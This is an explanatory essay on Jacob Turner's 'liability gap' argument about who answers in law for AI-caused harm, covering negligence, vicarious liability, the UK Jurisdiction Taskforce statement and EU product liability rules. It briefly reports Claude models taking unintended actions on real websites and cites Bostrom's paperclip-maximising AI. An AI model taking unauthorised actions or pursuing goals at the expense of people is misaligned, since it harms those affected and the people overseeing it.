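# Jacob Turner on who is legally responsible when AI causes harm

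## Why does Turner think AI leaves gaps in the law of responsibility?

Jacob Turner is an English barrister who wrote *Robot Rules* (2019), a book about how the law should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). The book grew out of a ten-minute speech for a conference on the future of law, which Lord Mance, a UK Supreme Court judge, had to address. Turner was his judicial assistant in 2016, and they chose the regulation of AI as the topic. Turner now practises at Fountain Court Chambers in London. His cases include *Thaler*, the 2023 appeal in which the UK Supreme Court considered whether anyone can patent an invention that an AI system devised, according to the chambers' profile, *Jacob Turner*. Law Pod UK's *AI and its impact on private law* (2026) reports that he also helped draft the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's non-binding statement on liability for AI harms (the UKJT Statement).

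Turner argues that existing law will sometimes fail to hold anyone responsible for harm an AI system causes. This "liability gap" arises when the rules make nobody liable, or when the victim cannot in practice prove that anybody is. He thinks even "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few tasks well, raises this problem because of the way it reaches decisions.

### What Turner counts as AI

Turner thinks lawmakers need a clear definition of AI, even though most people have a working idea of it without one. Drawing on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, he argues that people can obey a rule only if they can work out in advance what it covers. A loose definition can also cover things it shouldn't. Nevada's 2011 law on self-driving cars defined AI as the use of computers to make a machine duplicate or mimic human behaviour. Turner objects that this wording could cover headlights that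 come on automatically at night, although they need only a light sensor and a simple circuit. Nevada repealed the wording in 2013.

Turner defines AI, for the purposes of legal regulation only, as a non-natural entity's ability to make choices "by an evaluative process" (quoted in Tom Dent-Spargo, *Robot Rules Review*, 2019). An evaluative process weighs considerations against each other instead of following fixed instructions. Turner cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a rule either applies to a case or does not, while a principle has a weight that someone must balance against other principles.

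In a January 2019 lecture at Queen's University in Canada, which Queen's Law (2019) published, Turner made the same distinction between automation and autonomy. An automated program follows steps a person set (if yes, go here; if no, go there), so each outcome traces back to a human choice. The definition therefore excludes expert systems, which apply rules programmers wrote, and symbolic AI generally, the older branch of the field that uses explicit logic. It also excludes purely random processes, because they have no goal.

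The remaining systems mostly use machine learning, which means they work out from data or practice how to reach a goal. Turner's threshold is lower than the word "autonomy" might suggest, and an AI system need not be conscious to meet it. A system that combines symbolic methods with a neural network (a web of numerical connections adjusted by training) qualifies if the network has a decisive effect on the choice. Even a driver-assistance feature that controls only the steering, or only advises the driver, can qualify, though Turner accepts that special rules are less necessary when there is more human oversight.

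This definition already contains part of Turner's conclusion. It excludes any program whose every output traces back to a programmer's instruction, so anything he counts as AI has some distance between what people told it to do and what it did. The line between AI and other programs is also less clear than it sounded in the lecture. A trained neural network can be as deterministic as an old-fashioned program, always giving the same output for the same input. But no programmer chose the numbers inside the network, and nobody can easily tell from them why it gave a particular output. It would take a separate argument to show whether this difference matters in law.

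### Persons, things and two kinds of law

Private law governs what people and companies owe one another. The injured party brings the claim, and the court usually orders the wrongdoer to pay compensation, though it can order someone to do something or to stop doing it. Criminal law deals with wrongs against society. The state normally prosecutes, and a conviction leads to punishment. One event can lead to both kinds of case, as when a dangerous driver goes to prison and the cyclist he hit sues him for lost earnings.

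Both kinds of law divide the world into subjects and objects. A legal subject holds rights and owes duties, and can sue or be sued. An object, such as a van or a dog, is something that subjects own, use, sell or break. When a van injures somebody, the victim looks for a legal subject to hold responsible, such as the driver, the driver's employer or perhaps the firm that made the brakes.

Companies are legal subjects too, but they never strained the law's division between subjects and objects as Turner expects AI to. Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, explains in his foreword to the book that a company can act only through human beings, whereas AI will be able to act on its own initiative. The law now treats AI as an object, yet on Turner's definition AI makes choices, which only subjects have done until now. Turner finds this tension in every area of law he surveys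 in the book's third chapter, *Responsibility for AI*. One way to end it would be to give AI legal personality, as companies have, which he thinks lawmakers should consider seriously.

### How the chain back to a person can break

Turner's argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. The law attributes harm to persons through agency and causation.
2. An AI system makes choices that its makers did not make and could not predict.
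3. So when one of those choices does harm, the chain leading back to a person can break.

Agency, in the first premise, is the capacity to decide and to act on the decision. Turner describes a legal system as a constraint on human choices, through which people learn what will follow if they choose one way or another. Causation is the link the law requires between a person's conduct and the harm. What lawyers call an intervening act can break this link. For example, if a gardener leaves a spade on the lawn and a stranger picks it up and hits a neighbour with it, the stranger's free act comes between the gardener's conduct and the injury. In the lecture that Queen's Law published, Turner suggested that a sufficiently sophisticated and independent AI system could be an intervening act, which might absolve the people behind it.

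This would be worse than an ordinary break in causation. In the spade example, the neighbour can sue the stranger. If an AI system takes the stranger's place, the claim against the gardener still fails, but the neighbour has nobody else to sue, because the system is an object. *Legal Causation and AI*, a later study of the problem, points out that if AI can count as an intervening agent, people could avoid liability by using it. That risk is worrying, but it also gives judges a reason to refuse to treat AI that way. The study distinguishes autonomy from opacity, the difficulty of proving what happened inside a system. Opacity can defeat a claim even where a person's carelessness caused the harm. Turner's argument is mainly about autonomy, so better record-keeping would not answer it.

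For the second premise, Turner relies on examples. The best known is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Turner writes in *Why we need robot rules* that one of AlphaGo's moves puzzled everyone watching, including the people who had programmed it, and that only hours later did it become clear that this move had won the game. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules alone, without any record of human games, and beat an earlier version 100 games to none.

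AlphaGo is good evidence that makers can fail to predict a particular act, but weaker evidence that they cannot predict the sort of result they will get, since DeepMind built the program to win and it won. A great deal of law depends on that distinction, because a defendant who should have expected harm of a certain kind may be liable without having expected exactly how it would happen.

His other two illustrations concern who the maker is. Some AI systems now develop new AI, and the book cites research from 2016 and 2017 in which learning systems designed neural networks. A human is then at least two steps removed from the harmful choice. Users also increasingly shape a system after they get it, which Turner compares to training a dog rather than writing code. The developer can then blame the user for teaching the system a bad habit, and the user can blame the developer for building a system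 that could learn it.

Turner's comparison with dogs fits his argument awkwardly, though, because dogs choose, learn and surprise their owners, yet have never been legal subjects. Instead, English law makes an animal's keeper liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault. Turner also compares an AI system's designers to parents, whose children at some point become responsible for themselves, but unlike AI systems, grown children can be sued. Neither comparison shows that a gap is unavoidable, but both support the more modest point that blaming the original programmer every time will look less and less fair. Michael Cross, reviewing the book for the Law Gazette, contrasted AI with a bicycle, which will not redesign itself to go faster.

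Turner presented all this partly as a forecast. He said in The JC's interview *When robots go rogue* that AI still depended heavily on human input but was becoming more independent. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. This supports the premise that AI can do things its makers did not choose, but leaves open whether the makers could have foreseen those actions.

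A European Parliament report quoted in Cofone (2018) reasoned similarly. It argued that the more autonomous robots are, the less one can regard them as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user, and that the ordinary liability rules are therefore insufficient. In the Queen's lecture, Turner described a more gradual process. He expected lawyers in the short term to use every existing technique to tie an AI system's acts to some human choice, but he feared they would stretch the old concepts until these no longer constrained what people choose to do.

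### Case law or legislation

Sceptics reply that law normally grows by stretching existing principles. They see AI as one more technology, for which those principles need only some adaptation, and they think courts can adapt them as cases arise. Plenty of history supports them. Lim and Morgan list the steam engine, the motor car, mass production and the internet among the advances that drove developments in private law, although they too think AI appears to pose unique challenges. The modern English law of negligence grew out of a single judgment, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in 1932.

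A recent reply to Turner's argument targets its weak point by shifting attention from the machine's choice to the human choices around it. Even if nobody chose the harmful act, somebody chose to release the system and decided what powers it had and how closely to watch it. The American law firm Jones Walker reports Gervais and Nay's view that existing rules on when one party answers for acts done on its behalf already deal with the problem in practice. The firm adds that a defendant will gain more by showing how it limited the system's authority and what controls it had in place than by pointing to the machine's autonomy.

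Turner replies that test cases are rarely the best way to create new policy, especially where the decisions are ethically and socially difficult. Left to themselves, he writes, legal developments may be "haphazard and contradictory". Judges rule after the harm has happened, on whichever disputes reach court, using the evidence the parties can afford to bring. He wants governments to act first, working with companies, academics, lawyers and the public. In the book he goes further, arguing that the institutions that will write the rules should be built first. Neuberger, who made law as a judge himself, finds the preference for legislation over judges convincing.

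This reply concerns who should change the law and when. It shows that judges might close the gaps late or untidily, not that they would fail to close them. Turner also accepts that the new rules could be amendments to existing laws, which brings him closer to the sceptics than his description of AI as a unique technology suggests. They disagree about how far the old rules can be adapted, and settling that would require examining the rules one by one.

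Dent-Spargo, writing in the Robotics Law Journal, called Turner's case against the gradual approach convincing. But he found no further arguments in favour of that approach after Turner first discussed and rejected it, and he would have liked a longer treatment of the alternatives. Cross, who says he opened the book "instinctively hostile" to the idea of a new body of regulation for AI, had changed his mind by the end.

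### A delivery robot in a car park

An invented example, not one of Turner's, illustrates the disagreement. A shop buys a delivery robot. After the sale, the robot learns to cut across a car park, where it hits a pedestrian, whose injuries cost her £40,000. She could sue the robot's manufacturer, the separate company that developed its software, or the shop.

None of them told the robot to use the car park. The manufacturer can say that the robot did not behave this way when it left the factory. The developer can say that it supplied a way of learning routes but did not supply this route, and the shop can say that it played no part in making the software. If anything chose the shortcut, it was the robot, which has no money and which she cannot sue. A sceptic would reply that people chose to sell a machine that keeps learning and to send it out among pedestrians. The rule under which she brings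 her claim determines whether those choices are enough to get her the £40,000, and from whom.

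## Are the people behind an AI liable for carelessness, or as its employer?

The pedestrian hit by the delivery robot has no contract with the shop, the manufacturer or the developer. She would probably start with negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If that failed, she might argue that the shop should be liable for its robot's actions as it would be for a human courier's. This is called vicarious liability, one person's liability for another's wrong.

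The UKJT Statement of July 2026 deals with both claims. A team of six, including Lavy, Munden and Turner, drafted it and consulted a wider group of experts. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, whose chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the head of civil justice in England and Wales. English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier work on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court Chambers. The Statement covers harm that nobody set out to cause. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists the topics it leaves out, including data protection, intellectual property and public authorities' use of AI. The Statement defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", which is looser than Turner's definition but also rests on autonomy.

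### What a claimant in negligence has to prove

A claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it by doing less than a reasonable person would have done. She must also show that the breach caused her loss, and that loss of that kind was foreseeable.

*Donoghue v Stevenson* settled who owes this duty to whom. In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought her in a Paisley café, and said there was a decomposed snail in the bottle. She had no contract with anyone, but the House of Lords decided that the manufacturer owed her a duty if her account was true. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must avoid acts they can reasonably foresee are likely to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone so closely affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. A business that sends a robot out among pedestrians surely owes them this duty.

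Turner cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951) on breach of duty. A batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck Bessie Stone in the road outside. Balls had left the ground only about six times in some thirty years, and the House of Lords found that the club had not been careless, because a reasonable club could disregard so small a risk. Turner also cites the American case *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), where Judge Learned Hand expressed similar reasoning as a formula. A defendant is careless for not taking a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

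Suppose the robot's shortcut carries a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a £40,000 injury. The expected loss is £400 a year, so it would be careless not to spend £100 a year on keeping the robot out of car parks. Turner notes that English courts are less mechanical than this and may expect fewer precautions if the risky activity is socially valuable. The formula is also hard to apply to a learning system, because nobody has a figure for P, the probability of harm, before the robot has found the shortcut.

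Causation usually depends on whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. Courts can be generous to claimants on foreseeability. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a paraffin lamp by an open manhole, and it caused an explosion that burned a boy. The House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamp there, so it did not matter that nobody could have expected an explosion.

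### Whose conduct, and by what standard?

A court must decide whose conduct to judge before it can decide whether anyone was careless. It could judge the person who handed control to the machine. Turner cites the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the person in charge of a self-driving vehicle cannot claim from the insurer if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the vehicle drive itself when that was inappropriate.

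An AI can do harm even when people acted reasonably in handing control to it. Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, object that negligence law then gives "seriously skewed results". The ordinary rule imposes liability only where a human should have noticed something was wrong, yet many AI systems are designed to run without a human watching. A victim might therefore get damages for a person's mistake but not for the same mistake by a computer. They propose liability without proof of fault for injury and death, and would keep the existing rules for most other losses.

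In *The Reasonable Computer*, an article Turner discusses, the law professor Ryan Abbott proposed that a supplier who can show that its autonomous system is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only in negligence. The court would examine what the computer did rather than its design, and the supplier would pay if the computer's act fell below the standard. Abbott wanted to encourage automation wherever it would reduce accidents. He also argued that once computers are safer than people, courts should hold people to the computer's standard.

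Turner replies that Abbott's scheme cannot work until there are agreed standards for such systems, and in 2018 the international standards bodies had barely begun work on them. He draws a comparison with medical negligence. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, and later case law added that the practice must also be logically defensible. Courts have no comparable tradition to consult about delivery robots. Turner also refers to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else. Such a machine might be very good at its task and still do things no sensible person would do, so a good average record is weak evidence that a particular act was reasonable.

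The taskforce did not adopt Abbott's scheme, though he belonged to its expert group. It focuses on the conduct of people. Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI". Professionals are held to the standard of competent members of their profession. They can be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, failing to check its output, or not using AI at all. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a radiologist who reads a scan without an AI system that could have detected the cancer. This is partly in line with Abbott's second idea, since a machine's performance can raise the standard the law expects of a human, but only after competent radiologists have adopted the machine.

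### Can anyone foresee what a machine teaches itself?

In the foreword to Turner's book, Neuberger predicted that issues of foreseeability would arise "in rather new forms". Whether an accident was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. The developer will say that nobody could have expected this robot to learn this shortcut, while the pedestrian will say that a machine moving among people may hit one of them.

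In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a study of American law, Abungu (2026) favours the broader description. He argues that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because of what he calls abstraction choices, in which developers often give up predictability for better performance. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers claim they were surprised by behaviour that resulted from their own choices. In his view, courts deciding whether a developer owed a duty should treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents can injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing aims other than the intended ones). Courts would still examine the detailed facts when deciding breach and causation, so that liability does not become unlimited.

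Abungu probably overstates how much choice developers have. For many tasks, nobody knows how to build a fully predictable system that is as capable as a less predictable one. Still, a developer can withhold the less predictable system or release it with narrower powers, and a court can ask whether the developer's decision was reasonable.

The taskforce reaches a broadly similar result for England. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A court following the spirit of *Hughes* could read "of the kind" quite broadly. But *Hughes* concerned kinds of harm and the exception concerns kinds of act, so a defendant might still escape liability if its system did something unlike anything it had done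 before.

It is unclear whether greater autonomy helps the claimant. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode. That makes sense, since the user has less to get wrong. But A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the law of tort (civil wrongs) further. So autonomy may first shift responsibility from the user to the developer and then, as behaviour becomes harder to predict, start to release the developer too, which is the stage Turner's argument is about.

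A defendant's place in the supply chain matters as well:

- Users who are careless with AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.
- Developers of narrowly targeted applications, such as a tool for reading scans, are also likely to be liable. The tool's developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot and harmful. Sending out safety updates makes a duty more likely. That looks like a reason not to send them, but a developer who owes a duty anyway could breach it by failing to update.
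- Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, are mostly unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.
- Developers generally do not answer for criminals who misuse their products, any more than knife-makers do. The taskforce makes an exception for AI that is obviously dangerous and lacks suitable safeguards.

A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage.

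### Proving what went wrong

A claimant may know that an AI system injured her and still be unable to show that better testing would have prevented the injury. The taskforce thinks courts can handle this problem, because they can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and experts can run simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final text adds the principle of material contribution to damage. If several parties each breached a duty and together caused one injury, the claimant may need to show only that a particular party's breach materially contributed to it.

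Courts have gone further in a few cases. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to the dust. Scientists could not establish whose dust was responsible, so the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Similar reasoning might help claimants when nobody can reconstruct an AI system's decision. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares this problem to medical malpractice, where courts have long dealt with uncertainty over whether better treatment would have helped. These techniques help a claimant trace harm to somebody's breach, but they don't help if everybody was careful, because then there was no breach.

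Henderson (2026), in the American article *Rethinking Robot Liability*, is more confident in the ordinary rules. He argues that negligence and product liability are flexible, have a long record with new technologies and will work far better for AI than their critics suggest. He sees no good reason to impose liability without fault on AI as a whole, since an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. But he wants specific legislation for AI activities that could be catastrophic, and he relies on insurance where AI does harm without anyone having committed a tort. Turner would call such harm a liability gap, but Henderson claims the gap is small enough for insurers to fill most of it.

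The pedestrian's case against the shop depends on what it knew. She has a good claim if the robot had been crossing the car park for three weeks and the shop could see its routes on a screen, but the shop has a good defence if the robot hit her on its first crossing. She has a stronger case against the developer, because it built a system to learn routes among pedestrians and should have expected some of those routes to be dangerous. She would ask why the developer did not confine the robot to approved paths, or test what the robot did when it found a quicker one. Her claim against the manufacturer looks weakest, unless the brakes or sensors were poor. A court could reduce her damages if she was partly at fault, say by stepping in front of the robot while looking at her phone. The taskforce says that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so she gets nothing in negligence if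 all three companies took reasonable care.

### Treating the robot like an employee

If a human courier had carelessly cut across the car park and hit her, the shop would be vicariously liable, so she would not need to prove that the shop itself was careless. Turner discusses extending this liability to AI, and the sources he cites trace it back to the law of slavery and then to the law of master and servant. Roman law treated slaves as property and denied them legal personhood, but people who did business with a slave could sometimes sue the master.

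Modern English law applies two tests. The wrongdoer must be the defendant's employee or in a relationship akin to employment, and the wrong must be closely enough connected to the job. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the House of Lords held a company liable for a boarding-house warden who sexually abused children in his care. Turner also cites *Mohamud v Morrison* (2016), in which a petrol station attendant swore at a customer who had asked whether he could print some documents, followed him to his car, told him never to come back and then attacked him. The Supreme Court held the attendant's employer, a supermarket, liable because dealing with customers was his job and ordering this one off the premises was connected with it.

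The Supreme Court has since pulled back from wide readings of that case. In 2020 it held that the same supermarket chain was not liable for an auditor who had leaked colleagues' payroll data out of spite. The court asked whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that one could fairly regard it as done in the course of employment. An opportunity provided by the job was not enough. In 2023 the court restated both tests and applied the same close-connection test in a case about a rape by an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation.

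A delivery robot might satisfy the connection test more easily than some humans, because it has no grudges or private errands and was on its way to a customer when it hit the pedestrian. Under vicarious liability, the pedestrian would not have to prove that the shop could have foreseen the shortcut. A court could also treat the AI as an independent decision-maker, as Turner does, without pretending that a human had chosen the route. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* develops the idea in response to the problems such machines pose for foreseeability.

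However, an employer is vicariously liable for a wrong that somebody else committed, and under present law an AI cannot commit one. The taskforce concluded that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. Mandagere (2026) makes the same point to personal injury lawyers in *You could be liable for not using AI*. If an employee misuses AI, the employer can be vicariously liable for the employee, but this does not help a claimant when no employee did anything wrong.

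The Roman precedent suggests that this obstacle comes from the modern form of the rule, and Parliament could remove it. Turner also quotes the French Civil Code, which makes a person responsible for "things which are in his custody" as well as for other people, so a French court need not decide whether a robot resembles a person. Even if English law dropped the requirement of a legal person, a court would still have to decide whether the robot's behaviour made it a wrongdoer. A human courier is liable only if he was careless, and a court would need something like Abbott's reasonable computer to decide when a robot is careless.

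### Duties that a business cannot hand over

In its final text, the taskforce added another route, which comes close to vicarious liability in some settings. A few relationships carry a "non-delegable" duty, meaning that whoever owes it remains responsible even after giving the work to someone else. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, and hospitals owe a similar duty to patients. The taskforce's example is an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even though it took every reasonable step. It could then bring a contribution claim against the developer to recover some or all of what it had paid.

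A non-delegable duty might not make the trust liable for every wrong answer from the tool. The Supreme Court explained in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) that such a duty is a duty to ensure that whoever does the work does it carefully. If the trust and the developer were both careful, a court would have to decide whether a wrong answer from the tool is itself a failure of care.

If the delivery robot had run over one of the shop's own staff, the shop's duty as an employer might well have covered the injury. The shop probably owes no such duty to the pedestrian, who is a stranger to it, so she has to prove that someone was careless.

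Courts may find it easier to attribute an AI's words to a business. The taskforce thinks courts are likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. Customers who rely on bad information would then have a claim, even if the chatbot isn't treated as an employee. This approach only covers statements, so it wouldn't help someone knocked down by a robot.

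### Has Turner changed his mind?

In 2018 Turner wrote that there were difficulties in applying each existing set of rules to AI. Eight years later, the Statement he co-wrote with five others found "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures, and often no practical difficulty either. But the two texts have different subjects. Turner's book, written in a personal capacity, is about what the law should become. The Statement sets out what the law is, and Lavy told the Law Gazette that the team "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". Turner could therefore agree with all of it and still want Parliament to legislate. Because the Statement has six authors, it is also a poor guide to what any one of them thinks.

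In his 2019 lecture, Turner suggested that an AI's own choice might break the chain of causation. He seems to have changed his view since, or at least to have joined a text with a different emphasis, because the Statement treats liability as the likely outcome and escape from it as the exception. Its reasoning still partly reflects his earlier concern. In Freshfields' summary, an AI's autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions than one might expect of a product, but it is not always clear that anyone else could be legally responsible for them.

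Lavy also acknowledged that people had raised "liability gaps" during the consultation. One arises when deploying the AI was reasonable but it caused harm anyway. Another concerns proof of causation, though he thinks that gap is "more theoretical than real". The first is very close to what Turner described in the book, and negligence cannot close it, because a defendant who took reasonable care has a complete defence. It is hard to say how often such cases will arise. According to the Statement, negligence does not appear to have been applied to an AI failure so far.

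## Does product liability cover AI, before and after the EU's reforms?

Strict liability does not depend on fault, so it could help the injured pedestrian even if all three companies took reasonable care. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. Product liability is a form of strict liability that makes producers pay for the harm their defective products do.

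### Why producers pay without fault

Turner traces the idea partly to *Escola v Coca Cola* (1944), a Californian case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Traynor argued in a separate opinion that the manufacturer should pay even if nobody could show it was negligent. A manufacturer can anticipate some of these accidents, insure against the rest and spread the cost among its customers, while an injury can ruin the person who suffers it. Turner also argues from fairness that people who seek gain from an activity should bear its risks. Against strict liability, he cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who criticised its use in criminal law, and says the same criticisms apply to civil law. They seem weaker there, since a company can insure against damages but not against a conviction.

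Turner analysed the EU's Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which made producers strictly liable for damage caused by defective products. A claimant had to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product was defective if it did not provide the safety "which a person is entitled to expect", given its presentation, its reasonably expected use and when the producer put it into circulation. The claimant did not have to show how the defect arose or that anyone should have noticed it.

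### Where AI strained the 1985 Directive

The 1985 Directive covered movable things and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product or a service. The argument is older than the Directive, and Turner cites a 1981 article on it. A program on a disk looks like a movable thing, but one running on somebody else's server looks more like a service.

Turner discusses *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American case in which two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms. The court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also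 be a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of printed advice in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

Defects are also hard to define in a system that learns. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, from defects in the design itself and from inadequate warnings. Turner cites the 2016 death of a Tesla driver whose car, on Autopilot, drove into a lorry. The company said the system had failed to notice the lorry's white side against a bright sky. If the car worked as its makers intended, the claimant has to argue that the design was defective, and a court will probably ask whether a better one was available, which is close to the question it would ask in a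 negligence case. With the delivery robot, there is the further difficulty that nobody designed its route.

Article 7 gave producers several defences, two of which suit AI developers particularly well. The first applied if the producer showed that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The robot's manufacturer would point out that the robot learned its shortcut months later. The pedestrian would reply that the defect was the robot's capacity to learn dangerous routes, which it had from the start. The second defence applied if the producer showed that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, though member states could choose not to offer it.

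Turner criticises article 6(2), under which a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later. He thinks the rule may have been reasonable for traditional industrial products but "seems ill-suited for software", because everyone rightly expects updates and bug fixes. He considers this especially relevant to programs that learn. The rule is narrower than his criticism suggests, since it only prevents a court from treating the later product as sufficient proof of a defect. But the 1985 Directive also judged a product's safety at the time it was put into circulation, so a claimant would have struggled to argue that the producer should have sent a patch two years later.

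### What the 2024 Directive changes

When Turner wrote, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had promised guidance by mid-2019 on applying the old rules to new technology. In 2022 it instead proposed replacing them, which led to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or the 2024 Directive.

The new Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier. The 1985 Directive still governs earlier products, so courts will use both for years. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the new Directive against a private company, but judges must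 interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

| Issue | 1985 Directive | 2024 Directive | Liability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Status unclear | A product, even if people use it through the cloud | Closed, except for non-commercial open-source software |
| Learning after sale | No specific rule | A listed factor in assessing defect | Narrowed |
| Defect arising after sale | Producer has a defence | No defence if the cause is software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control | Closed while the manufacturer keeps control |
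| Undiscoverable defect | Producer has a defence, unless the state excluded it | Defence survives, but covers knowledge gained while the manufacturer has control | Narrowed |
| Later, better product | Not enough to prove a defect | Same rule, now extended to updates | Narrowed by the rule on missing safety updates |
| Proof | Claimant proves damage, defect and causation | Same burden, eased by disclosure and presumptions | Narrowed |
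| Damage | Death, injury, and private property above a €500 threshold | Includes recognised psychological harm, non-professional data and mixed-use property, with no threshold | Open for purely financial loss |

The 2024 Directive treats the unpredictability that worried Turner as a reason for liability. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, the European Parliament and Council write that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The binding article only makes a product's ability to keep learning one of several circumstances to consider when deciding whether it is defective, and a claim still requires a defect.

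Judges therefore have to decide how safely the public can expect a machine to behave. They might compare it with a careful human, an average human or the best machine on the market, and the Directive does not specify which comparison to use. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), thinks the traditional test works poorly for AI products because they exhibit "behavior" instead of static conditions. She points out that product liability has no standards for the behaviour of products, although fault-based law has them for people and companies. Ryan Abbott tried to solve much the same problem in negligence with his reasonable computer standard.

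The rule on control is more definite. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. During that time, it cannot defend itself by showing that a defect in the software arose after the sale. The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer also loses this defence if it could have sent a necessary safety update and didn't. Cutting products off from updates to give up control would be risky, because a product that goes on learning when nobody can correct it may well be defective on the day it is sold.

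Turner's gap is most likely to survive in the defence for undiscoverable defects. Courts judge whether a defect was discoverable by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot plead its own ignorance. But, as with foreseeability in negligence, the result depends largely on whether a court describes the defect broadly, as a tendency to learn dangerous routes, or narrowly, as this one shortcut.

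An English judgment of 2001, which Turner cites on another point, favours claimants. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags did. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence does not protect a producer that knows of the risk, even if it cannot find the flaw in a particular item. If a court reasoned this way about AI, the defence would rarely protect producers. Member states can also remove the defence for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it, so a country could make developers of certain AI systems liable even for harm from undiscoverable risks.

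Claimants also get help with evidence. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant material, in an understandable form if necessary. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, so this presumption would have helped Gladys Escola, the Californian waitress. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

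A court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works, or even why that makes her case hard to prove. This should matter most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true. In Ireland, claimants already succeed if their account is more likely than not, so the presumption may help them little. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

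### Two identical robots

Suppose a shop in an EU country has two identical delivery robots. The manufacturer put one on the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. Each robot learns to cut across a car park and injures a pedestrian there.

The November robot falls under the 1985 Directive. It is a movable thing, so the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer, but the software developer may argue that its code was never a product. The pedestrian must prove the defect in the ordinary way, and national procedure determines whether she can see the robot's records. If she proves the defect, the manufacturer will argue that it arose after the sale.

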